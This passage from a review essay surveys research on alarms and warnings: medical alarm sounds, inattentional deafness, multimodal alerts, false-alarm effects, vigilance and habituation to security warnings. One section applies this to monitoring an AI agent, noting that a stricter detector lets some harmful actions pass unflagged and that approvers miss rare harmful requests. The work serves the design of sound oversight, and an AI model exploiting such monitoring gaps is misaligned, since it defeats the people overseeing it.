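*On the Role of Auditory Feedback in Robot-Assisted Movement Training after Stroke* mentions a more direct proposal by Sanderson and colleagues, who suggest conveying urgency through pitch, speed or tone quality instead of using melodies to identify the equipment. A nurse would then know how fast to move but not what to bring, and might need both pieces of information in a room with several machines.

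An urgent sound can be too unpleasant to be useful. According to *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, many pilots first react to an aggressive alarm by looking for a way to silence it, before they analyse what it means. The criteria for habituation suggest that very intense signals should keep their effect longer. If so, making an alarm harsher may slow habituation but give people a stronger reason to switch it off.

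An alert can signal how likely a problem is, rather than how serious it is. Sarter describes "likelihood alarm displays", which indicate that a failure is possible, probable or certain. When workload is high, these displays are better than on/off alarms at helping operators decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. Under the earlier rule for responding, a graded alert lets the monitor ignore a "possible" failure when responding would disrupt other work, and check it when there is time.

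### Recognisable sounds and the 2020 medical standard

When IEC 60601-1-8 first appeared in 2006, it included eight short melodies, each for a different kind of problem, such as a drop in oxygen or a power supply failure. All the high-priority melodies had the same rhythm, so listeners could tell them apart only by pitch pattern. The links between the melodies and their meanings were subtle. For example, the ventilation alarm rose and fell in pitch like a breath, and the power alarm fell in pitch.

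UXPA Magazine's *Auditory Displays in Healthcare* points out that nobody had tested the melodies with representative users before they entered the standard. When researchers later tested them, clinicians found them hard to learn, even after hearing them repeatedly on more than one occasion, though those with musical training did better. In 2008 the designer of the melodies called for their replacement.

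Edworthy, Reid and colleagues compared the melodies with four alternatives. The first was a set of auditory icons, everyday sounds linked to their meaning, such as drumming for the heart and a rattling pillbox for drugs. The second added a short alarm signature to the same icons. The third copied the rhythm of the words, with six pulses for "cardiovascular". The fourth used simple sounds that would still work through a poor loudspeaker.

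Each participant heard the ten sounds in one set once, with their names, and then tried to identify them over ten rounds with feedback. Groups with auditory icons were right about 80 per cent of the time in the first round and improved in later rounds. The group with the standard melodies did worst overall. In a second experiment, 124 people sat inside a ring of eight loudspeakers and pointed out where each alarm came from. All but one of the new sets were easier to locate than the melodies, which matters because a nurse on a ward has to find the right bed.

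The icons may work because of their meaning or simply because they sound different from one another. McDougall, Edworthy and colleagues, in *Searching for meaning in sound*, varied the two separately. They assigned 64 people to sets of sounds that were either meaningful or abstract, and either similar to one another or varied. People learned meaningful sounds more easily, especially when the sounds were also easy to tell apart. A second experiment tracked participants' eyes as they looked at a picture of an operating theatre. They were most likely to look first at the correct device when the sounds were meaningful and varied.

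Auditory icons also helped clinicians. In *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018), 20 anaesthesia providers tried to identify alarms in a simulated intensive care unit. Those who heard icons were right 88 per cent of the time and took 12 seconds to respond, compared with 43 per cent and 15 seconds for those who heard the standard melodies. The icon group was right about twice as often; the paper describes them as 26 times more likely to identify an alarm because it compares odds. Providers who heard the standard alarms were also more likely to report fatigue and a high workload.

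*Recommendation of New Medical Alarms based on Audibility, Identifiability, and Detectability* (2019) describes a further simulation that helped select the best icons. The 2020 revision of the standard then adopted auditory icons.

Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, had 83 volunteers identify alarms while doing a second task. Letters appeared one by one on a screen, and the volunteers had to press a key whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. Three different alarms sounded repeatedly over a few minutes. Volunteers who heard icons identified about 10.7 of 12 alarms in roughly 2.9 seconds each, while those who heard tones identified about 9.6 in 3.6 seconds. The two groups did about equally well on the letter task. The difference in accuracy is much smaller than in the intensive care simulation, perhaps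 because there were only three alarms to tell apart.

Alarms on a ward often overlap. *Experimental Evidence Shows That Auditory Icon Clinical Alerts Work Better Than Tones* (Edworthy, 2025) reports scores out of 1 of 0.78 for single icons and 0.41 for single tones. When two alarms sounded together, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.20. If a pair counts as correct only when the listener names both sounds, two independent attempts would give similar scores, 0.61 and 0.17. Most of the fall would then come from having two sounds to name, and little from interference between them.

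Other sounds can seriously interfere with alarms. One sound masks another when it is louder at the same frequencies, so an alarm made of only a few frequencies is easy to mask. The standard's melodies can mask one another when several devices sound together. Hospitals could reduce this by setting volumes according to priority, and manufacturers could reduce it by varying the timing of the tones. Everyday sounds used as alarms contain many more frequencies, so another sound is less likely to mask all of them.

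The evidence that auditory icons work better than the old melodies is strong, but it comes largely from one group of researchers. Edworthy led the project that produced the new sounds, so replications by others would be useful. The melodies were also easy to improve on. In some experiments, spoken alarms and "spearcons" (speeded-up speech) have done better than icons. The standards committees did not consider speech viable, partly because a global standard would have to choose a language and partly because patients and visitors would understand the alarms.

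Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the icons. Many devices still use one general alarm for every problem, so a nurse who hears it again cannot tell whether the first problem is continuing or a new one has begun.

### Continuous sound

A pulse oximeter measures how much oxygen a patient's blood carries. In an operating theatre it usually beeps with every heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen level falls. *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* calls this sonification, the use of sound to represent data. At 75 heartbeats a minute, the anaesthetist hears a new reading every 0.8 seconds without looking away from the patient.

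Like a dashboard, a pulse oximeter's beep gives information before the oxygen level reaches an alarm threshold, but the listener doesn't have to decide when to check it. Listeners soon stop noticing a steady beep, but habituation is partly specific to the stimulus, so a change in pitch should bring their attention back. A slow decline may be harder to notice, because each beep is almost the same as the last. Most listeners can't tell an exact oxygen level from pitch alone, so they need the screen for the number.

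Researchers are trying to extend the idea to other measurements. *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG* converts a feature of the heart's electrical signal that indicates a blocked artery into sound. The designers reduced a continuous measurement to five levels so that the sound would vary less but listeners could still tell the states apart. For ambulance crews, they chose a version that balanced detail against distraction. Trainee rescue workers learned to classify the sounds quickly, and the researchers plan a randomised trial in a simulated emergency.

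That compromise applies to all continuous sound. Hearing one patient's pulse is helpful in an operating theatre, but hearing 12 in an open ward would be a constant din. Sonification therefore suits someone who follows one or two changing values much better than someone who supervises 50 systems.

### Alarms that people do not hear

People can fail to notice a loud alarm when something else fully occupies them, a failure psychologists call inattentional deafness. Dehais and colleagues tested this in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*. In a simulator, 28 pilots each made two landings during which an alarm sounded. One landing also involved windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind.

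All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in the calm landing. During the windshear, 11 of them (39 per cent) neither reported it nor reacted appropriately. Poor hearing cannot explain this, since the same pilots heard the alarm in the calm landing. Habituation and the cry-wolf effect are also unlikely, because the alarm had hardly been repeated and the pilots had responded to it in the calm landing. Some pilots might have heard the alarm during the windshear and deliberately ignored it, but that would not explain why so many failed to report it.

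The order of the landings seems to have mattered, as pilots who had already heard the alarm during the calm landing were more likely to notice it during the windshear. Of the 11 who missed it, eight had faced the windshear first and three had made the calm landing first. If each order had 14 pilots, 57 per cent of those who faced the windshear first missed the alarm, against 21 per cent of the others. Dehais and colleagues suggest training pilots with realistic cases.

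There are at least two explanations for why people miss auditory alarms. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* describes load theory, which holds that a demanding task leaves few mental resources for noticing an unexpected sound. The paper cites experiments in real flight as well as simulators. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* considers whether the brain instead gives vision priority over hearing through direct connections between the two. If vision suppresses hearing specifically, people might still notice a vibration, but if the cause is general mental load, they might miss that too. Sklar and Sarter's busy pilots did notice vibrations, which fits the second explanation better. However, their task was to watch for mode changes, so they were expecting the signal.

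The number of different sounds may add to the problem. *Busy and confused?* describes an experiment in which 60 people performed a simulated flying task at three levels of mental load while listening for one, two or three different tones. Earlier evidence indicated that both mental load and a complex mix of sounds can impair attention to alerts. This complicates the argument for giving every medical problem its own alarm, because more sounds can give a nurse more information only if recognising them does not become a further burden.

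### Combining channels

Alerts that combine several channels should fail less often than those that use one, because each channel fails in different circumstances. The benefit is smaller than multiplying the channels' failure rates suggests, because being busy can make a person miss signals on two channels at once. Suppose a person monitoring a system is busy half the time and misses 40 per cent of sounds and 30 per cent of visual signals while busy, but none otherwise. That person misses 20 per cent of sounds and 15 per cent of visual signals overall. A combined alert would fail 6 per cent of the time, rather than the 3 per cent expected if the misses were unrelated, because all the misses occur in the busy half.

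Many experiments on combined alerts involve cars that ask the driver to take over. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes a study by Politis and colleagues that tested every combination of sound, light and vibration. Drivers took over faster when urgent requests used several channels, and took over less well when requests were purely visual. In *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, drivers in a simulator received one of four combined requests while doing a medium or heavy task. They took over fastest when the request combined sight, sound and touch. Across takeover experiments more broadly, drivers tend to respond sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request.

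Several meta-analyses cover such experiments, but they address different questions. Burke and colleagues (2006) used 43 studies to examine the effects of adding sound or touch to visual feedback, and *The benefits of multimodal information* compares visual feedback with and without touch. Feedback often guides something a person is already doing, such as tracking a target or fitting a peg into a hole. In *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design*, Lu, Wickens and colleagues (2013) examined performance when a second task interrupts the first, which is closer to the situation of someone monitoring a system.

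More recent meta-analyses focus on driving. *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares warnings that use one sense with warnings that combine several. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* covers 19 studies of takeover requests that use touch, and examines where on the body the driver feels the signal. Both measure response time. A driver can respond quickly and still steer into the next lane, so studies that also assess takeover quality are more informative about safety.

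An alert's channel can also affect when people deal with it. Sarter describes an experiment by Latorella in which people took longer to acknowledge an interruption when they were busy with a listening task than with a visual one, because they had to attend to the speech before it was gone. They also took longer to start an interrupting task that arrived visually, since a message on a screen would still be there later. Visual prompts therefore suit decisions that can wait, but people may put them off even when time is short.

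McFarlane compared ways of timing an interruption. Immediate interruptions brought prompt responses but caused more errors in the task people were already doing. When people could negotiate the timing, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but sometimes dealt with the interruption too late. This is another reason to reserve alarms for urgent problems and use dashboards or prompts for the rest.

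If every alert uses every channel, people may find it harder to tell what an alert means. *Buzz Buzz* argues that drivers are less likely to mistake a vibration about road conditions for a takeover request if the vibration comes on its own, because takeover requests are likely to use several channels. According to Sarter, people who expect a signal in one channel detect it faster there but are worse at detecting a signal in another.

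Results may differ for people outside the usual samples. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of takeover requests involved almost only drivers with normal hearing, and it compares visual and tactile requests under normal hearing and simulated hearing loss. Hearing loss might slow drivers' responses by making the driving scene harder to follow, or it might make no difference because neither request uses sound.

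### What a single session can measure

Most of these experiments lasted one session. Participants learning medical alarms in the study by Edworthy, Reid and colleagues heard 100 sounds in 30 to 60 minutes, and intensive care staff can hear more alarms than that in a single shift. Volunteers in the 2025 study completed three scenarios of four or five minutes each, and Dehais's pilots made two landings.

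Repetition generally helped over these short periods. Listeners became better at naming alarms from round to round, pilots who had already heard the alarm missed it less often, and drivers tend to take over faster after a first takeover in the same experiment. People were still learning what the signals meant and how to respond. Habituation could have been developing at the same time, hidden by the gains from practice. Participants also had a good reason to keep listening, because they knew an experimenter was waiting for their response.

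The anaesthesia providers went through the simulated intensive care unit twice, and the earlier studies of the standard melodies tested clinicians more than once. Those clinicians still confused the melodies, even with a little more practice. But these studies measured whether people could identify an alarm they were listening for, not whether a nurse still notices it after six months.

The ranking of alerts could change over that time. Nurses who work with the old melodies every day may eventually learn them, which would reduce the icons' advantage. Icons might also lose some of their effect because they resemble ordinary sounds, although their variety could equally help them stand out. Edworthy, Reid and colleagues also tested a version of the icons with an added signature, partly to make it clearer that the sound was an alarm. In their short test, listeners recognised the icons equally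 well with and without it.

Long exposure may also explain some of the differences between people. In *Interruptions*, Arroyo and Selker compared heat, smell, sound, vibration and light as ways to interrupt someone. Responses varied much more between people than between channels, and people's sensitivity to a channel depended on their exposure to it earlier in life. Arroyo and Selker did not control that exposure, so other differences between participants could account for part of the effect.

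## Experiments on false alarms and rare signals

The alerts in the experiments on sight, sound and touch were mostly true, so participants had little reason to doubt them. Cry-wolf experiments vary how often an alert is true and record how people respond. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early work, which he collected in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then threatened them again. They showed less fear when the threat was repeated, which he called the false alarm effect.

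In some of his experiments, participants could also protect themselves at any moment before the shock was due. They received three successive warnings, A, B and C, which together lasted three minutes. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. If people generally decide at the first warning, following a mild alert with stronger ones may help less than a designer expects.

A cancelled threat differs somewhat from a detector's error. A storm that turns away at the last minute was a real danger when the forecaster issued the warning, but the householder who boarded up the windows may see only wasted effort. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

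### Matching responses to the odds

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) shifted the question from how false alarms affect fear to how they affect work. He gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students answered alarms roughly as often as alarms were true, a habit known as probability matching. The other 10 per cent answered all the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) report the same proportions in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

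Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is usually a poor strategy, though it feels like a sensible compromise. If the alarms look alike, each has the same chance of being true, so the best response to one is the best response to all. If 25 of 100 such alarms are true, someone who ignores all of them makes 75 correct decisions. Someone who answers 25 at random makes only 62 or 63, by answering about six true alarms and ignoring about 56 false ones. Matching also does poorly when missing a true alarm is ten times as bad as having to respond. With a penalty of 1 point for each response and 10 for each missed true alarm, answering everything adds up to 100 points, answering nothing to 250 and matching to about 213.

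People do the same in tasks without alarms. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general tendency to spread choices over several options even when this reduces the total reward. People who believe they have spotted a pattern in a random sequence, as many do, are more likely to match. Answering a few alarms that are probably false can also be useful, because a monitor who never answers may not find out that the detector has improved. That would justify an occasional check, but hardly checking as many as one alarm in four.

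### What people do when they can check

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) reported four experiments with 256 students in all. The students controlled quality in a simulated chemical plant while calculating orders for supplies. About six containers a minute passed a detector, which showed a green or red light, and the student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. The detector always caught 80 per cent of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers varied the predictive value of the red light from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing the share of bad containers from 5 to 81 per cent. Students practised with feedback and then saw figures for the detector's true reliability.

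In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half of the session, students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.1 answered only about 16 per cent of them, while those at 0.7 and 0.9 answered nearly all. At the lower values, the averages looked like almost perfect probability matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically everything. Group averages can therefore look like probability matching when they combine people who ignore most alarms with people who answer them.

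A correct decision earned two points and either kind of mistake lost two, so when the alarms' predictive value was below 0.5, a student's best strategy was to ignore every alarm. Students with these less accurate alarms also completed more orders.

In the second experiment, 80 new students had a button that showed whether the container was actually bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. Ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90 per cent. The button should have made little difference if students had ignored alarms out of laziness or irritation, or because a repeated red light no longer caught their attention.

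They seem to have done this against their own interest. At a predictive value of 0.1, a check prevented a wrong decision one time in ten and so gained an average of 0.4 points over ignoring the alarm. In the first experiment, students with the less accurate alarms completed an order about every ten seconds and earned 1.5 points for each, so eight seconds of checking lost them roughly 1.2 points. Students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.5 or less completed 19 per cent fewer orders than their counterparts who could not check. However, they judged 98 per cent of alarms correctly at a predictive value of 0.1, compared with 87 per cent at 0.9, where many students believed the red light without checking.

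Students therefore ignored alarms mostly because they had no better way to deal with a doubtful one. They were keener to avoid missing a bad container than the points justified. They accepted a 10 per cent risk of reworking a good container but went to some trouble to avoid a 10 per cent risk of passing a bad one, although both mistakes lost two points. The story about a chemical plant may have made a miss seem worse. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following an alarm than for one made by ignoring it.

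Making each check longer had little effect on whether students ignored alarms. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Giving students more to do had a much larger effect. Another 60 students had a third task, replacing the plant's coolant, but could still check an alarm in eight seconds. Those whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.1 ignored most of them. At 0.3, checking remained the most common response. A monitor who ignores alarms on a busy shift may therefore be willing to check them on a quiet one.

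Response times also depend on predictive value. Manzey and colleagues report that Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, found mostly quick responses at predictive values of 0.39 and above, and a clear shift to slow ones at 0.25. These thresholds may not apply in other settings, because the point at which a response stops being worthwhile depends on how serious a miss would be.

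In the chemical plant experiments, the researchers varied the alarms' predictive value by changing how common bad containers were, so students with the least trustworthy alarms also had the fewest real problems. They may have ignored some alarms because problems were rare, not because the alarms were often false.

### Whether false alarms spoil the silence too

The theory of compliance and reliance predicts that false alarms make people slower to act on an alert but don't stop them from relaxing when there is none. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that they published as a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the trials. One group had no aid,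 one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time. One of the imperfect aids made only false alarms and the other only misses, with 32 errors each in 80 trials.

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds to respond when the alarm was true, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for those with no aid. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds.

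The false-alarm aid never missed a fault, so students doing the joystick task could safely have watched only the target until the alarm sounded. Surprisingly, even before any alarm, they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, evidently because they were looking at the gauge when they didn't need to. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded pilots' eye movements. As Dixon and colleagues describe it, that study also found that frequent false alarms drew attention to the gauges, although the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

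False alarms may have this effect because people notice them more easily than misses and conclude that the whole aid is bad. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, likewise note that people's dependence on an aid can vary with how obvious its errors are. Alternatively, students may have been preparing for the next alarm. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds after the start, so a student who glanced at the gauge early would be ready to judge the alarm when it came. This would be a sensible response to frequent alarms and need not mean that students distrusted the silence. The miss-prone aid sounded only eight times, so the two aids differed in the number of interruptions as well as the kind of error. Dixon and colleagues propose equalising the number of interruptions to separate the two effects.

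Manzey and colleagues, however, found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. When green lights were nearly always right, the students who could not check them trusted them no matter how many red lights were false. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to test this, and they cite several contrary results, including one by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. It is fairly safe to say that false alarms mainly reduce compliance. Whether they also reduce reliance probably depends on the task, especially on how often the alarm interrupts it.

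Researchers have also wondered whether people neglect an aid because its errors differ from those they would make. A cautious baggage screener, for instance, might prefer an aid that also raises too many alarms. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used points to push participants towards caution or boldness in a simulated screening task. Participants did not favour the aid whose bias matched their own.

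### The 70 per cent threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that people are better off without an aid if its reliability, the share of all cases in which it is right to sound an alarm or stay silent, is below about 70 per cent. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies, giving 1 for a significant benefit, −1 for a significant harm and 0 for no clear difference, with scores of 2 or −2 in a few cases. They then fitted a straight line relating score to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

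An aid can do harm even when the person is free to disregard it. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm aid were worse at spotting faults (d′ = 2.04) than students with no aid (d′ = 3.03). An alarm takes attention whether or not the person believes it, and a doubtful one gives the person something extra to check.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of a simple score, and a somewhat different set of 12 studies. The crossing point was similar, at 0.65, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

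The evidence for harm is limited. Only two of the 12 studies found that people with an aid did worse than people without one, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point. In one of the other studies, people did far better with an aid that was 67 per cent reliable than with none. The harm in the two studies may reflect the difficulty of a busy pilot watching a difficult gauge more than the effects of automation in general.

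The type of error also matters, which a single reliability threshold does not take into account. At 60 per cent reliability, the results of Dixon and colleagues ranged from a very large harm when the errors were false alarms to a small benefit on one measure when they were misses.

Reliability is also a misleading measure when problems are rare. One of the aids in the analysis was 95 per cent reliable but caught only 40 per cent of targets. Judging by its other figures, about one event in 20 was a target, so an aid that never sounded would have been just as reliable. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. The software passed the 65 per cent mark if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no alert, and failed if they counted none. Whether a product passes can therefore depend on which uneventful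 cases someone chooses to count. Predictive value avoids this problem, but Rein and colleagues found no dependable link between it and the benefit of an aid.

The 70 per cent figure is therefore best read as a summary of some early experiments. A designer who wants to know whether an alert helps would do better to compare how people perform the actual task with and without it.

### Alerts that state their own likelihood

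Labels such as "possible" and "probable", as in the likelihood displays that Sarter describes, can help even a monitor who has no way to check an alarm. Suppose 30 of 100 identical alarms are true. If answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, a monitor who can't check does best to ignore them all, and is right 70 times. Suppose instead that the detector labels 25 of the alarms "probable", of which 20 are true, and the other 75 "possible", of which 10 are true. A monitor who answers only the probable ones is right 85 times, although the detector is no more accurate.

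Manzey and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which such alerts significantly improved people's decisions when they had no other information. The benefit should be smaller when people can check an alarm directly, since a good check already shows whether the alarm is true.

People may still make poor use of a stated likelihood. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty in each trial. One person working with the aid performed little better than predicted by the least efficient models of how two sources might combine. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

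A simple calculation gives an idea of how much of the aid's benefit is wasted. If two observers' errors are unrelated, the best possible d′ for the pair is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. A person with a d′ of 2 could therefore reach 3.6 with this aid, or about 96 per cent correct when targets and non-targets are equally common. The person alone would score 84 per cent and the aid alone 93, so a person who merely obeyed the aid would gain nine percentage points. Stating the likelihood is easy and can help, but a designer can't assume that a monitor will weigh it properly.

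### Signals that hardly ever come

A detector with few false alarms creates a different problem for the monitor, who may spend hours waiting for something to happen. Norman Mackworth studied this kind of waiting in the 1940s, after concern that wartime radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps as the watch went on, and much of the increase came in the first half hour.

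Later researchers have disagreed about what causes this vigilance decrement. Some argue that continuous watching is hard work that uses up mental resources, others that it is so dull that the mind wanders. The remedy also depends on whether watchers have lost sensitivity to signals or only become more reluctant to report them. Rest may restore sensitivity, but a reluctant watcher may need a reminder of the consequences of a miss.

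Rarity also affects people who search for only a few seconds at a time. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for weapons and tools in simulated baggage images, and the volunteers missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare. People who rarely find anything tend to end each search sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report a target.

Demanding stronger evidence can be rational when signals are rare. If half of the bags contain a weapon, a screener with a d′ of 3 who wants to make as few errors as possible should use a criterion that misses about 7 per cent of weapons. If only one bag in 100 contains a weapon, the same screener, with the same eyesight and effort, should use a criterion that misses about half of them, because catching more would mean stopping too many innocent passengers. To bring the miss rate back to 7 per cent, the screener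 would have to treat a missed weapon as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary search. That is surely reasonable at an airport, but a screener who gets complaints about delays every day and never hears about a missed weapon may not weigh the two errors that way.

### The cost of having fewer alarms

In the earlier example of an AI agent, raising the detector's threshold cut the daily alerts from 209 to 16, of which six were true. Each alert became more believable, but the monitor would receive one only about every 90 minutes, and a true one only every four hours.

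How much this matters depends on what the person monitoring has to notice. A loud alarm is hard to overlook even if it is the first of the day, unlike Mackworth's double step. When alerts are conspicuous, having fewer false ones should be a clear gain. The danger is greater when the person must also find problems that the detector misses. Four harmful actions a day now pass without an alert, hidden among nearly 10,000 others, and someone watching a dashboard for them is working in almost exactly the conditions in which people perform worst.

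Approval prompts fall somewhere in between, because a prompt is impossible to overlook but the harm in the request may be subtle. An approver who sees one harmful request in 1,000 is like a baggage screener who rarely sees a weapon. A designer can make targets less rare by planting test items among the real requests. A designer who instead filters out harmless requests before they reach the approver should track the share of requests that are harmful as well as the total. If the filter removes mainly harmless requests, harmful ones become more common among those that remain, which should help the approver. If it also blocks the obviously harmful requests, the only harmful ones left for the approver are rare and hard to recognize.

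### Students playing for small stakes

Most of these participants were students who stood to lose a few euros at most. The first chemical plant experiment probably exaggerates how often people would ignore alarms where lives are at stake, because it treated a miss as no worse than a false alarm. At a predictive value of 0.1, ignoring every alarm is right only if a miss is less than nine times as bad as an unnecessary response, and a missed cardiac arrest is clearly worse than that. The experiments may also overstate how readily people comply when alarms are usually true, because the students responded with a click and, as Manzey and colleagues point out, real responses usually take much more work.

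The effect persists when the stakes are higher. Breznitz's volunteers expected an electric shock, and cancelled threats still reduced their fear. In the chemical plant experiment, the stakes were low, but students still checked alarms more than their payment justified.

Professionals may cope better with imperfect aids. In the studies that Rein and colleagues compared, certified air traffic controllers performed about the same or somewhat better with aids that were 67 and 75 per cent reliable than they did without aids, while students' performance suffered most. But the controllers also had a different task and a different kind of aid, so their training may not explain the difference. Expertise gives only limited protection against missing rare targets. Later experiments found that newly trained airport screeners and radiologists also missed more targets when targets were rare.

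## Experiments that repeat the same warning over days and weeks

Participants in the cry-wolf experiments had good reason to doubt the alerts, so those experiments can't separate habituation from distrust. To study habituation by itself, researchers have to repeat an alert while holding its accuracy steady. Computer security warnings suit this well, because they can be shown to ordinary users with the same message on the same screen as often as researchers like.

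For a long time researchers mostly inferred habituation from what people did or said. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews 11 earlier studies, all of which lasted a single session. In one, by Krol and colleagues, 81 per cent of participants ignored a download warning, and 56 per cent of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Such explanations are weak evidence of habituation, because people habituate without being aware of it and frequent exposure is also a convenient excuse.

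### Brain scans and eye movements

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen levels in the blood, which vary with the activity of nearby nerve cells. It can locate a change to within a few millimetres. When someone sees the same picture again, the parts of the brain that process it respond less, an effect called repetition suppression. Neuroscientists still debate why. The cells may need time to recover, or the brain may have come to expect the picture. Recent work suggests that both play a part.

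An eye tracker records fixations, the brief pauses between eye movements during which a person takes in detail. People look at fewer parts of a picture they have seen before, even if they don't consciously recognise it. Eye tracking doesn't show whether someone will obey a warning, because a person can look at it carefully and still click through.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply when people saw a warning for only the second time, and fell further after that. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance each time they were shown. A second experiment, which tracked mouse movements, also favoured the polymorphic design. Neither result showed whether the novelty would wear off in a few days.

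### Five days in a scanner

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for five days in a row, while also tracking their eye movements. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (2017) first reported this experiment, and the 2018 paper reports it again, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. Twenty security warnings each appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 each appeared four times a day but looked different each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle, or a zoom. The other images were ordinary software screens, including 20 new ones every day. The new screens were a check on tiredness, which should weaken the response to new and repeated images alike.

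The average number of fixations on a warning fell 19 per cent, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The time spent looking fell 11 per cent, from 2.35 seconds to 2.08. Participants still looked at the warnings for about two of the three seconds available after seeing each one up to 20 times.

Within a day, people made about a quarter of a fixation fewer each time a warning was repeated, a drop of roughly 0.8 from the first showing to the fourth. Overnight, they regained 0.37 fixations on average, about half of what they had lost. Recovery also seems to have weakened over the week. Recovery in looking time averaged 36 milliseconds a night but shrank by about 28 milliseconds from each night to the next, a trend that would leave none by the fourth night. The brain scans also showed recovery in most of the relevant areas on days two to four but not on day five. A direct test for a downward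 trend in the scans was not significant, which is unsurprising with 15 people.

Fixations fell more slowly on the polymorphic warnings than on the fixed ones. In the statistical model, fixations fell within a day by 0.31 per showing for fixed warnings and 0.20 for polymorphic ones. Over the week's 20 showings, the declines were closer, at 0.115 and 0.091 per showing. But the polymorphic warnings started with about 0.7 or 0.8 fewer fixations, and participants could not fixate on the animated ones while they were moving. If the fitted lines are right, the fixed warnings were still getting slightly more fixations at the end of the week. Total looking time was almost the same for both kinds. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people habituate more slowly to a changing warning, but not that they look at it more.

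The scans are better evidence that the response declined than of how much it declined. Vance and colleagues searched the whole brain for areas where activity fell, then measured the fall in those same areas. This tends to exaggerate an effect, because the search is more likely to pick areas where chance made the fall look larger. The eye-tracking figures don't have this problem.

### Three weeks of installing apps

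The field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* measured behavior. Vance and colleagues built an app store that offered students ten apps each weekday for three weeks. They asked the students to install three of the ten on their own Android phones each day and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data.

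The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of these four, and made each student pass a quiz on the four before starting. They also pretended that the store belonged to someone else and that they could not vouch for its apps. They warned students that reviewing too many dangerous apps might lose them their course credit.

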